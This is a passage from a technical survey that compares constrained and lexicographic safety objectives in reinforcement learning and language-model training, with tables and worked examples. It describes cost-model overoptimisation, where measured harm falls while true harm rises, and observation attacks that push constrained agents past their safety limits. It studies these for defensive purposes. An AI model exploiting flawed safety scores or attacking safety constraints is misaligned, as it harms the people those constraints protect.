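Rectified Policy Optimization has the best result in every column. Its average reward also rose slightly for both language models, while that of Safe RLHF fell. GPT-4 still rated more than a quarter of Rectified Policy Optimization's answers as unsafe, so setting a limit for every answer in the training objective does not ensure that every answer meets it.

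Other recent work still limits the average cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers to each prompt, and return the one with the highest R − λC. A higher λ lowers the average cost, so they can find the right λ by bisection on a small calibration set of prompts. They warn that this λ may be wrong if users send different prompts. For example, if harmful requests are more common in use than in the calibration set, the average cost can exceed the limit even though neither the language model nor the cost model has changed.

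### Learning the constraint itself

Safe RLHF sets the limit for its cost scores by hand. Li and colleagues consider cases where nobody can write down either the cost or the limit, such as a passenger's sense of when a manoeuvre becomes dangerous. In their method, people compare pairs of runs and label each run safe or unsafe. The limit on the learned cost is fixed at zero, so the safety labels determine where the real limit lies.

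As Li and colleagues warned, a model fitted to comparisons tends to underestimate the rare runs with very high costs. Their correction adds a "dead zone". The usual label term for an unsafe run is −log σ(Ĉ), where Ĉ is the learned cost of the run, and they replace it with

−log σ(Ĉ − δ).

With δ at 1, training pushes the cost of an unsafe run towards values well above 1 rather than just above zero. This provably gives unsafe runs higher learned costs at every stage of training. The method also adjusts δ during policy training to bring the share of runs the model considers unsafe closer to the share that people label unsafe.

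They tested the method on simulated robots, using a computed cost in place of human judgement. The table compares the true cost of the trained policies in three navigation tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Task and limit | Method given the true cost | Ordinary comparison model | With dead zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | 20.7 | 27.0 | 18.5 |
| Push, 35 | 36.2 | 41.9 | 34.9 |
| Button, 40 | 38.3 | 50.8 | 37.5 |

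Policies trained with the ordinary comparison model exceeded the limit in five of six tasks, while those trained with the dead zone stayed within it in all six. The dead-zone policies earned less reward in every task. In Push, for example, reward fell from 4.09 to 3.20.

However, the dead zone raises the cost of every unsafe run without measuring how bad each one was. Labels show how often a policy breaks the limit but not by how much, which is what the ordinary model gets wrong for the worst violations. A δ of 2 made the policies too cautious. The method also assumes that people never mislabel runs, so a run wrongly labeled unsafe gets the same increase in cost as a real crash.

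### Rules that rank safety above helpfulness

Several methods for language models give safety priority without a multiplier. In an early example, *Llama 2* (Touvron and colleagues, 2023), Meta trained separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. An answer's reward was its safety score if the prompt was tagged as covering a risky topic or the safety score was below a threshold, and its helpfulness score otherwise.

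This resembles a thresholded order, since helpfulness counts only once an answer is safe enough. But the two kinds of score share one scale, so a less safe answer can score higher than a safer one. With a threshold of 0.15, an answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while an answer that passes the threshold but has a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

A small error in the safety score can change whether an answer is scored on safety or helpfulness. If a harmful answer to an untagged prompt should have a safety score of 0.10 but gets 0.16, only its helpfulness counts. A harmless answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets no credit for being helpful. The tags provide some protection, because a harmful answer to a tagged prompt is scored on safety however high its safety score is.

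SafeDPO applies the priority to the training data. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other, without a separate reward model. SafeDPO adds a yes-or-no safety label to each answer (*Suan*, 2026). If raters preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it swaps the two, so the safe answer is always treated as the preferred one (*BSO*, 2026). SafeDPO also requires an extra margin of preference in pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, which *BSO* calls a heuristic that does not follow from the objective.

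With correct labels, no amount of helpfulness can outweigh the difference between safe and unsafe, but random label errors turn this strict priority into a finite preference. Suppose that raters always prefer a harmful but detailed answer to a refusal, and that the harmful answer's safety label is wrong one time in ten. Nine pairs in ten then train the model to prefer the refusal, and the tenth trains it to prefer the harmful answer. Without the extra margin, the best fit to these data has odds of nine to one for the refusal, whereas correct labels would push the odds up without limit.

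Labeling safe answers as unsafe produces needless refusals. If both answers in a pair are safe but someone labels only the more helpful one unsafe, SafeDPO swaps the pair and trains the model to prefer the less helpful answer. If one label in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, this happens to 9% of pairs in which both answers are safe.

Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025), in *ProSocialAlign*, describe their method as lexicographic. It is meant for conversations with people in distress, where a refusal may itself do harm. They say that hard constraints first eliminate harmful continuations, and the method then chooses among the safe ones by five qualities, such as empathy and truthfulness.

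Their procedure is softer than this. They train a copy of the language model on harmful questions and answers and calculate how its parameters changed. They keep the largest changes and subtract a multiple of them from the original model's parameters. Then, at each step as the resulting model writes, the method multiplies the probability of each possible next word by a power of the probability that a reward model gives that word.

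Neither step reduces any continuation's probability to zero. The final log probability is a weighted sum of the two models' log probabilities, so a continuation that the first step made unlikely can become likely again if the reward model favors it strongly enough. Mistakes in the harmful examples also affect every later answer. The subtraction may do little to prevent a kind of harm that the examples leave out, and it may make the model worse at giving harmless medical advice if the examples include such advice.

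### A fixed penalty and a product

Pandit and colleagues penalize the policy when its average cost exceeds the limit, using a fixed weight λ. The fixed weight avoids the oscillation of a learned multiplier, and it gives a guarantee about the final policy instead of about an average over rounds. They prove that if every reward is between −R_max and R_max, the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε whenever λ ≥ R_max/ε.

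The theorem seems to need twice this weight. Let π̂ be the policy with the best penalised score and π* the best policy within the limit. π̂ scores at least as well as π*, so λ times its violation is at most J_r(π̂) − J_r(π*). That difference can be as large as 2R_max, so the violation is bounded only by 2R_max/λ. If rewards are never negative, the difference is at most R_max and the printed condition is correct. In either case, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate λ and do not calculate R_max, so the theorem gives no specific bound for the models they trained.

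Their penalty still applies to an average, and they acknowledge that it does not make every answer safe. But the classifier's scores are between 0 and 1, so an extremely safe answer cannot score below 0 and offset unsafe ones. If the average is limited to 0.1, at most about one answer in ten can score near 1, however safe the rest are. In their tests, people preferred the resulting model's answers to those of existing methods in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

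OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) bases the reward on the answer rather than the request, so that a model can give the safe part of an answer instead of refusing outright. The reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a completely unsafe answer gets zero reward, however helpful it is.

When the reward is the product of helpfulness and safety, the rate at which it trades one for the other at intermediate scores depends on both. An answer with helpfulness 0.9 and safety 0.5 gets a reward of 0.45, and a completely safe answer with helpfulness 0.3 gets 0.30, so training favours the riskier answer. The product always increases with safety if the answer is at all helpful, whereas a violation penalty does not apply to harm below the limit.

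When the reward is helpfulness multiplied by a safety score, errors in the safety score matter most for the most helpful answers. If the safety score is 0.2 too high, the reward is too high by 0.2 times the helpfulness. A harmful answer with helpfulness 0.9 that should have a safety score of 0 then earns 0.18, which is more than a safe answer with helpfulness 0.1 earns.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation can do more damage than the optimiser's curse, because the true cost may rise while the measured cost falls. Suppose that one possible answer in a thousand is harmful but gets a score of −20 from the cost model, and that no other answer scores below −10. If a system writes ten answers and returns the one with the lowest score, it returns one of these harmful answers about 1% of the time. It does so 63% of the time with a thousand answers and almost always with ten thousand, while the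 measured cost falls at each stage.

A strict lexicographic order would act like this system, because it always favors the lowest measured cost. A limit of zero creates no incentive to lower a score from a correct −1 to −20, unless the limit applies to an average. In that case, one answer with a false score of −20 can offset four harmful answers with correct scores of 5. Rectified Policy Optimization removes this incentive by applying the penalty to each answer separately and counting all scores below zero the same.

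In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) train a language model on several reward models at once and find the score at which each one stops tracking the quality of the answers. To prevent overoptimisation, they use constraints to keep each score from rising past that point, with learned multipliers weighting the reward models. They also find that these points depend on how the reward models are correlated, so an engineer cannot safely find each point separately.

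The same idea suggests a floor for a learned cost. If scores below −5 no longer correspond to safer answers, training should not push them any lower, and a thresholded order removes the reward for doing so. Finding the right floor requires a second measure of harm that is more reliable than the cost model, at least for a sample of answers.

Peng and colleagues got very different safety results from two measures. According to the cost model, which they also used in training, Rectified Policy Optimization removed 93% of Alpaca-7B's unsafe answers. According to GPT-4, it removed 63%. For Safe RLHF the figures are 83% and 36%. The cost model also rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO for Alpaca-7B, while GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. This reversal is consistent with overoptimisation, since Safe RLHF trains against cost scores and SACPO does not. But GPT-4 judged answers to a different set of prompts, some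 probably harder, and it too rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO for Llama3.2-3B.

Li and colleagues' 2026 experiments with simulated robots give stronger evidence, because the simulator reports the true cost. In the Button task, the policy trained on the ordinary comparison model satisfied its learned constraint but settled at a true cost of 50.8, above the limit of 40. Li and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on the Safe RLHF data. Its average cost score was −3.03 with the dead zone and −2.97 with ordinary Safe RLHF. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the answers, and the harmlessness win rates were 82.1% with the dead zone and 76.5% with ordinary Safe RLHF. If its judgements are right, models with nearly equal average cost scores can differ noticeably in safety.

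### Ordered heads with learned errors

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a lexicographic design for agents that people can correct or switch off. The agent has five separate utility functions, or heads. The first four reward deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects, and the last rewards doing the task. The heads are ranked by weights spaced far enough apart that no gain on a lower head can make up for a violation on a higher one.

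Nayebi states a bound on the probability that an agent with learned heads violates any of the safety properties. The bound holds if each head has a mean squared error of at most ε and the agent's plans fall short of the best by at most ε. Such a guarantee is unusual for a lexicographic method, since a small error can reverse a strict order.

A weighted sum of heads can give the top head priority if its weight is large enough. Suppose that a violation lowers the top head's score by at least g, and that the combined score of the lower heads differs by at most B between any two options. Any weight above B/g on the top head then rules out violations. If the learned top head can be wrong by up to e for each option, the measured gap may shrink to g − 2e, so the weight has to exceed B/(g − 2e). Doubling the weight is enough when e is a quarter of g, but no weight is enough when e is half of g or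 more.

A fixed smallest gap is therefore essential. Such a gap is plausible for a clear event such as disabling an off switch, but less so for truthfulness or side effects, where violations can be arbitrarily small. In the earlier four-policy example, the gap between A and B was only 0.001.

A mean squared error is also a poor guide to the worst errors. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its average, the share of options with an error above g/4 is at most 16ε/g². If the typical error, √ε, is a tenth of g, this share can be as high as 16%.

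That percentage applies to options drawn from the distribution used to measure the error. The agent instead takes the option with the highest total, which favours options whose violations the top head misses. The bound therefore protects people only if the error stays small on the options the agent chooses through planning. Overoptimisation breaks this condition for heads trained on human judgements.

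## Noise in what the agent observes

An agent trained on correct costs can still cause harm in use because it misreads the state. Suppose a delivery robot drives along corridors, half of them empty and half occupied by people. Driving fast earns 10 and driving slowly earns 4 in either kind of corridor, but driving fast past people counts as a failure. In training, the robot always observes correctly whether a corridor is occupied. If it drives fast in empty corridors and slowly in occupied ones, it never fails and earns 7 on average.

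In use, its camera misreads one corridor in five, whether or not people are there. The robot now drives fast past people in 10% of corridors (0.5 × 0.2). Its average reward is still 7, because it wrongly drives fast as often as it wrongly drives slowly, so nobody would notice the problem from the reward.

The table compares a 0.06 limit on the failure probability with a strict safety-first order, for a robot trained with perfect readings and for one trained with the noisy camera.

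| Readings in training | Objective | Failures in training | Failures in use | Average reward in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | Limit 0.06 | 6% | 14.8% | 7.36 |
| Perfect | Strict order | 0% | 10% | 7 |
| Noisy | Limit 0.06 | 6% | 6% | 5.8 |
| Noisy | Strict order | 0% | 0% | 4 |

With perfect readings, the robot can drive fast in 12% of occupied corridors and still meet the limit, and camera errors add to those failures. With noisy readings, the robot meets the limit by driving fast in only 60% of the corridors that look empty on camera. Under the strict order, it always drives slowly because a corridor that looks empty may have people in it.

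When readings are noisy, the strict order also loses one of its advantages, which is that a single policy is best from every starting state. Whatever the camera shows, the best policy is to drive fast if the corridor is empty and slowly if it is occupied. The robot sees only the reading, so it cannot follow both policies. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a related result by Huan Zhang and colleagues, that a globally optimal policy may not exist when an adversary chooses the disturbance.

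### Robustness as lost reward

Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives*, describe observation noise as a random map T from true states to observed ones. They published a revised version as *Bounded Robustness in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (2024). T(y | x) is the probability that the agent observes y when the true state is x. For the robot's camera, T(empty | occupied) is 0.2. The agent applies its rule for y while it is really in x, so its actions in x follow a disturbed policy:

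π_T(x, u) = Σ_y T(y | x)·π(y, u)

Here π(y, u) is the probability of taking action u after observing y. The robustness regret is the reward lost to the noise, J_r(π) − J_r(π_T). A policy is maximally robust if its regret is zero or less.

The robot's safe policy has a regret of zero, although the noise raises its failure probability from 0 to 10%. If 70% of corridors were occupied, the noise would raise its reward from 5.8 to 6.28 and its failure probability to 14%, and the policy would still count as maximally robust. Noise cannot raise the reward of a policy that already earns the highest possible reward. But a safe policy usually gives up some reward, so noise can increase both its reward and the harm it causes.

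Jarne Ornia and colleagues identify four sets of policies that lose no reward to noise, each containing the one before:

- Constant policies have the same action probabilities in every state, so no misreading can change what the agent does.
- Fixed points satisfy π_T = π. If a camera confuses adults with children but never people with an empty corridor, a policy that treats adults and children alike is a fixed point.
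- Policies with zero noise disadvantage may change their actions under noise, but in every state they visit, the new actions are worth as much on average as the intended ones.
- Maximally robust policies may lose reward in one state and gain it in another, as the robot does.

None of these properties makes a policy safe. For example, a robot that always drives fast has a constant policy but fails in half of all corridors.

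### Reward first, robustness second

Engineers rarely know T before they deploy an agent, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues train with artificial noise whose only fixed points are constant policies. Uniform and Gaussian noise both qualify. They use it to move the policy towards constant ones, which no noise can affect. Because a constant policy is usually useless, they rank reward first and use the multiplier method of Skalse and colleagues to keep reward within a tolerance ε of the level that ordinary training reaches. In each state x that the agent visits, they also draw an artificial reading y and adjust the policy to bring its action probabilities for x and y closer together.

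The final policy's reward is provably at most ε below the optimum, or below a local optimum if the ordinary algorithm finds only a local one. The proof bounds the reward lost to robustness but not the robustness gained, which depends on how the real noise compares with the artificial noise.

The experiments used three small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection. In LavaGap and LavaCrossing, the agent has to reach a target without stepping into lava, and in DynamicObstacles it has to avoid moving obstacles. The agent sees each cell as integer codes from 0 to 9, so only fairly large noise can confuse it. The noise was uniform, Gaussian or adversarial. The uniform noise shifted each number by up to 2 in either direction, or 1.5 in LavaCrossing, and the Gaussian noise had a spread parameter of 0.5.

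The table gives the reward of the median agent among ten. PPO is the ordinary algorithm, and the robust version of PPO adds uniform artificial noise during training. SA-PPO, by Huan Zhang and colleagues, penalises the agent for acting differently when an adversary disturbs its readings.

| Task | Noise in use | PPO | Robust version | SA-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | None | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
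| LavaGap | Uniform | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| LavaGap | Gaussian | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| LavaGap | Adversarial | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| LavaCrossing | None | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| LavaCrossing | Uniform | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| LavaCrossing | Gaussian | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| LavaCrossing | Adversarial | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| DynamicObstacles | None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| DynamicObstacles | Uniform | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
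| DynamicObstacles | Gaussian | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DynamicObstacles | Adversarial | −0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

The robust version did best against random noise and lost almost no reward when there was no noise. SA-PPO did best against adversarial noise in all three tasks. The choice of artificial noise mattered most in LavaGap, where training with Gaussian noise instead gave a reward of only 0.21 under adversarial noise. With a different base algorithm, A2C, the method gave no protection against adversarial noise in LavaCrossing. The median also doesn't show how badly the worst of the ten agents did, which matters most for safety.

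In these experiments, Jarne Ornia and colleagues introduced the robustness objective only after a third of the training. When they used it from the start, the agent often settled on a constant policy that never solved the task.

Their ordering guarantees most of the reward first and then maximizes robustness within the allowed tolerance, which is the reverse of putting safety first. This also helps safety in the grid worlds, because an agent that steps into lava earns nothing. It would not help the delivery robot, which earns the most reward by always driving fast. Noise cannot change the robot's actions under that constant policy, so the policy scores highest on both objectives. If the engineer ranked cost first and robustness second, the robot would always drive slowly, which has zero cost and is equally unaffected by noise.

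### Attacks on a constrained policy

In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Zuxin Liu and colleagues measure the extra cost rather than the lost reward. They consider problems in which breaking the cost limit would bring more reward. If the agent can mix policies, the constrained optimum has a cost exactly at the limit, so any disturbance that raises its cost breaks the limit.

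Any policy that earns more reward than the constrained optimum breaks the cost limit, since otherwise it would be the optimum. An attacker can therefore make the optimal policy unsafe by disturbing its observations in a way that raises its reward, without knowing anything about the costs.

Liu and colleagues build two attacks on this analysis. At each step, the cost attack searches a small range around the true state for the reading that leads the agent to the action with the highest estimated future cost. The reward attack does the same with future reward. Against the delivery robot, both attacks make every corridor look empty, so the robot always drives fast, earns 10 and fails half the time.

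They tested the attacks on simulated cars, drones and four-legged "ants" that had trained with a PID multiplier and a cost limit of 5. In the Run tasks, the agent earns reward for speed but has to stay between two boundaries and under a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, it earns reward for following a circle that extends beyond the safe region. The table gives average costs over five training runs. The last two columns describe agents that trained under the reward attack.

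| Task | No noise | Random noise | Reward attack | Reward attack, after training under it | Reward given up without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.0 | 11% |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 20.5 | 78.8 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Ant-Run | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Car-Circle | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 1.7 | 39% |
| Drone-Circle | 4.6 | 14.3 | 20.0 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Ant-Circle | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 3.0 | 34% |

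All six ordinary agents met the limit without noise, but random noise alone pushed four of them over it. In Car-Run, the reward-maximising attack raised the reward from 561 to 625 while causing nearly one violation per step. An attack that minimised reward left the average cost below 1.2 in all four tasks where Liu and colleagues tried it. Engineers who look for the disturbances that reduce reward most may therefore miss the ones that cause safety violations.

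### Training on disturbed readings

To protect the agent, Liu and colleagues disturb its readings throughout training, so the multiplier responds to the cost under attack, as it did for the robot that trained with its noisy camera. They widen the range of disturbance gradually because a strong attack at the start can keep the agent from learning. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same difficulty, noting that attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, while weak ones produce little robustness.

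In theory, a policy that meets the limit under the worst possible cost attack meets it under every disturbance of the same size. In the experiments, agents trained under the cost attack met the limit against that attack in all six tasks but exceeded it against the reward attack in five. The cost attack relies on a learned critic and a local search, so it was evidently not the worst possible attack. Agents trained under the reward attack did better, exceeding the limit under one of the two attacks in three tasks, with a highest average cost of 6.8. However, a simpler attack, designed only to change the agent's actions as much as possible, raised the cost in Drone-Circle to 12.3.

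Liu and colleagues also combined SA-PPO's penalty with the cost limit. In Car-Run, this lowered the cost under the reward attack from 184 to 12, but in Ant-Run the cost stayed at about 120. The same penalty had protected reward well in the grid worlds. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result for its own attack, with a similar penalty reducing the cost and adversarial training giving inconsistent protection. The better defence probably depends on the attack, so an engineer should test against several attacks.

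Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider disturbances that are linked over time and can grow from one step to the next. Instead of training an attacker, they train a cost critic that assumes the worst at every future step:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ·E[max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum covers every action a′ that some reading within the allowed range could make the agent take in the next state s′. The limit applies to this worst-case cost. The formula printed for training the critic has a minimum instead of a maximum, which is probably a misprint because a minimum would estimate the best case.

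They report that the method reduced cost under attack by a factor of up to 190.77 in four tasks. The size of such a factor depends mostly on how close the final cost is to zero. In Car-Run, Liu and colleagues' training reduced the cost by a factor of about 4,600.

### What a tighter training limit can do

An engineer might instead leave a margin by training with perfect readings and a stricter limit. For the delivery robot, if the camera misreads a share q of corridors and the training limit is d, the failure probability in use is

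(1 − q)d + q/2.

With q at 2%, a training limit of 0.051 keeps the failure probability in use at 0.06. With q at 20%, even a training limit of zero leaves a failure probability of 0.10, and no margin is enough once q exceeds 12%. A stricter limit only stops the robot from driving fast in corridors that look occupied, so it can still drive fast in occupied corridors that look empty.

The results from Liu and colleagues show the same weakness. The Drone-Run agent had zero cost without noise, which left the whole limit of 5 as a margin, yet random noise raised its cost to 20.5. The Ant-Circle agent had a margin of only about 0.5 but stayed within the limit. In these two cases, the policy's sensitivity to its readings mattered more than its margin.

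Liu and colleagues prove a bound that includes this sensitivity. Disturbances of size at most ε raise the expected cost by at most

2LεC·(1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²)·(p + γ/(1 − γ)).

L is the rate at which the action probabilities change with the reading, so Lε is the most that the noise can change them. C is the highest cost of a single step, and p is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. With C at 1 and γ at 0.995, the discount used in the experiments, the bound stays below 5 only if the noise changes the action probabilities by less than about 0.006 percentage points, which means the agent almost ignores its sensors. The bound covers the worst case, so a policy that responds more to its sensors may still be safe, but an engineer could not use the bound to choose a practical margin.

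A margin is more useful if the engineer measures how much the cost rises under realistic noise, then lowers the training limit by that amount. The stricter limit produces a different policy, so she then has to repeat the measurement. The margin still covers only the kind of noise she tested.

If the robot takes three independent readings of each corridor and goes by the majority, it misreads 10.4% of corridors instead of 20%. Its failure probability falls to 0.052, within the limit, and its average reward is still 7, which no margin can achieve. Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that methods that model the system, and so can filter out noise, may outperform theirs. But going by the majority depends on the errors being independent. If glare affects all three readings in the same way, the robot still fails in 10% of corridors.

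## Experiments that compare the two approaches directly

In 2022, Skalse and colleagues trained three lexicographic learners and three constrained ones on the same three simulated tasks, ten times each. The lexicographic learners' first objective was to minimise cost, and their second was to maximise reward. LDQN filters actions by their learned cost, using neural networks instead of tables. LA2C and LPPO adjust the policy's parameters and use a multiplier to hold the cost near the lowest level that training has reached.

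The constrained learners had different objectives. RCPO, the early multiplier method by Tessler and colleagues, maximised reward under a limit on expected cost. AproPO searched for a policy whose expected reward and expected cost both fell within set ranges. VaR-AC maximised reward under the constraint that a run's cost stay below a fixed level with a probability of at least 95%. That level was 10 in the first task, 5 in the second and 1 in the third.

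### A different winner in each task

In CartSafe, the agent balances a pole on a cart. It earns more reward the higher the pole is and incurs a cost when the cart leaves a safe region. Of the six learners that took cost into account, all but VaR-AC became fairly safe. Among those five, LDQN earned the most reward, about as much as ordinary learners that ignored cost. RCPO and AproPO earned the next most, while LA2C and LPPO reduced cost further but earned less. LDQN did not fully solve the lexicographic problem, because its policies sometimes left the safe region even though, as Skalse and colleagues note, the task allows high reward without ever leaving it.

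In GridNav, the agent crosses a grid to a goal while avoiding unsafe squares. Each step has a 10% chance of going in a random direction. LDQN was the safest learner but earned no reward, because it mostly stayed near the start. LA2C and LPPO earned the most reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR-AC. RCPO earned little, and AproPO did badly on both reward and safety.

LDQN may have done what a strict order requires. Random moves make any trip past unsafe squares slightly risky, so if no unsafe squares are near the start, staying there is safest, as staying switched off was in the earlier example. LA2C and LPPO would then have earned their reward because they did not reach the lowest possible cost. Another possible cause is LDQN's slack, which was 5% of the best action's value. When the safest action's cost is close to zero, so is the slack, and small errors in the learned costs can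 determine which actions pass the filter.

In Intersection, the agent drives a car through dense traffic. It earns a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and incurs a cost of 1 for each collision. All six learners were about as unsafe as an agent that acts at random. LA2C and RCPO earned the most reward. RCPO's limit was very loose, allowing an average of one collision per run, which no policy can exceed if a run ends at the first collision.

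Skalse and colleagues conclude that their methods generally compare favourably with constrained ones. But LDQN, which did well in CartSafe, produced a useless agent in GridNav, and results often differed as much between learners of the same family as between the two families.

### Limits that do not match

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the learners solve somewhat different problems, but consider them similar enough to compare. In CartSafe, RCPO could incur a cost of up to 10 without penalty, whereas the lexicographic learners had to keep reducing cost. A constrained learner that uses this allowance therefore scores worse on safety, and a lexicographic learner that gives up reward to avoid the same cost scores worse on reward, even if both solve their own problems perfectly.

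A fair test would give the lexicographic learner a slack equal to the cost limit minus the lowest attainable cost. LDQN's slack was 0.1% of the best action's value in CartSafe and 5% in the other tasks, regardless of the cost limits, and the filter applied it to each action separately.

Skalse and colleagues also varied LDQN's slack in CartSafe from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and found that its performance changed gradually. This suggests that LDQN's result there does not depend on one particular slack value. The test does not show how the constrained learners would have compared under stricter or looser limits.

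The costs in all three tasks came directly from the simulator, so the learners faced chance and errors in their own estimates, but no errors in the safety measure itself. Skalse and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward signals in a separate experiment, which measured how learning time grows with the number of objectives. That experiment used a single noise level and included no constrained learner.

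### LexiSafe's two phases

LexiSafe, the method by Yang and colleagues that learns from recorded runs, imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to the better ones. Let A_c be an action's cost advantage, the amount by which its future cost exceeds a typical value for that state, and let A_r be the same quantity for reward. The weight of a recorded action is

exp(−β_c·A_c) in the safety phase, and

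exp(β_r·A_r − λA_c) in the reward phase,

where β_c and β_r control how strongly the method favours better actions, and λ is a multiplier that enforces a cost limit.

LexiSafe's reward phase is an ordinary constrained method, so training the same network on the same data with and without the safety phase could show what lexicographic ordering adds. Yang and colleagues instead compare LexiSafe with methods that also differ from it in other ways.

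The published algorithm takes one safety step and one reward step in each round, so its phases do not form a strict order either. The safety steps keep lowering cost after the policy has met the limit, while the reward steps may raise it again. The resulting policy is a compromise that neither a strict order nor a plain constraint would produce.

Yang and colleagues suggest calculating the measured cost that controls λ from a random batch of the recorded data. This may be a flaw, because that data reflects the cost of whichever policy collected it. λ would keep rising if that policy was over the limit, however safe the new policy became, and would fall to zero if it was under the limit, even if the new policy was dangerous. Their version for several costs uses a cost critic's predictions instead.

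The critic is deliberately biased towards caution. Training penalizes underestimates of cost with a weight of 0.7 and overestimates with a weight of 0.3. If half the recorded actions in a state have a future cost of 0 and the other half 10, the critic learns a value of 7 instead of the average, 5. The method uses the same weights for reward, where they make the critic optimistic.

### LexiSafe's results

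Yang and colleagues tested LexiSafe on twelve simulated robot tasks against five other methods. BC-Safe imitates only the safe records, while COptiDICE and CPQ are constrained methods. FISOR uses hard safety constraints, and LSPC-O first learns what is safe and then maximises reward. The table shows averages over the twelve tasks. Rewards are on a standard scale for each task, and cost is divided by the limit, so a policy with a cost below 1 counts as safe.

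| Method | Tasks within the limit | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| LSPC-O | 12 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| FISOR | 12 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| BC-Safe | 9 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| CPQ | 7 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| COptiDICE | 4 | 0.52 | 2.45 |

LexiSafe earned the most reward on average and stayed within the cost limit in all twelve tasks. But its cost was higher than FISOR's in every task, so FISOR would always rank above it under a strict lexicographic order. Yang and colleagues say that the size of a cost below the limit is irrelevant, which is the standard a constraint sets, and LexiSafe did well by it. Its closest competitor, LSPC-O, also considers safety before reward, so the gap between them is weak evidence about how lexicographic and constrained objectives compare.

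Each result comes from 250 test runs of only five separately trained policies. In one swimming task, LexiSafe's average cost was 0.92 of the limit, so some of the five policies may have exceeded it. Every method had the same limit, which makes this comparison fairer than the one from 2022. The learners had to estimate costs from limited data, but Yang and colleagues did not vary the amount of error in the recorded costs.

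They also tested LexiSafe's version for several costs on recorded driving data, with one cost for crashes and another for speeding. Whichever cost had priority, LexiSafe brought it within its limit first, then the other cost, and then increased reward. For comparison, they trained a learner on reward minus a weighted sum of the costs. They fixed the weight on speeding at 1 and tried weights from 10 to 5,000 on crashes, but found no satisfactory policy.

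This comparison tests fixed weights rather than a multiplier that adjusts to a limit. It also gives little evidence about priorities, because LexiSafe met both limits whichever was ranked first, and ranking makes no difference when one policy can meet every limit. A better test would set crash and speed limits that no policy can meet together and check whether the learner gives up the lower-priority one.

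### How much data the guarantee needs

Yang and colleagues prove a bound on how many records LexiSafe needs to achieve an accuracy of ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number is

(T⁴/ε²)·d_θ·L·max(c²K_c, r²K_r).

T is 1/(1 − γ), roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. The network has d_θ parameters in L layers, and c and r are the maximum cost and reward per step. K_c and K_r measure how poorly the records cover the situations that the policies from the safety and reward phases encounter.

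Halving ε requires four times as much data. The experiments use γ = 0.995, so T is 200 and T⁴ is 1.6 billion, which must then be multiplied by the size of the network. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds may be very loose for deep networks and that the coverage terms are hard to estimate.

The proof bounds the cost of the policy from the safety phase and the reward of the policy from the reward phase. It does not bound the cost of the reward-phase policy, which is the one an engineer would deploy. It also does not account for bias in the recorded costs, such as missed collisions.

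### Prioritised subtasks

*LPPG-RL*, which Ruiyu Qiu, Rui Wang and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, criticises constrained methods for treating constraints as an unordered set. If the constraints conflict, there may be no solution, and the method has no rule for deciding which one to give up. The objection is fair when there are several costs, although solving constrained problems in series, as Tercan and Prabhu describe, does follow an order. The objection doesn't apply when there is only one cost, because there are no other constraints to rank it against.

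Like Tercan and Prabhu's method, *LPPG-RL* follows the nearest direction to an objective's gradient that does not harm the objectives ranked above it. If g_s and g_r are the gradients of safety and reward, and following g_r would reduce safety, this direction is

g_r + λg_s, where λ = −(g_s·g_r)/|g_s|².

A multiplier method with the same λ would move in the same direction, but it builds λ up from past violations, while *LPPG-RL* calculates it from the current gradients. At each update, *LPPG-RL* also picks a random objective to improve while protecting those ranked above it, so that the agent keeps practising the important ones.

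The tests used a small map with an obstacle between the start and the goal. The agent's priorities were to stay on the map, avoid the obstacle and reach the goal, in that order. The table shows average scores over ten training runs, where higher is better. LPA is Tercan and Prabhu's method.

| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | 100 | −19 | 714 |
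| LPPO | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| *LPPG-RL* without random choice of objective | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| *LPPG-RL* | 98 | 0 | 427 |

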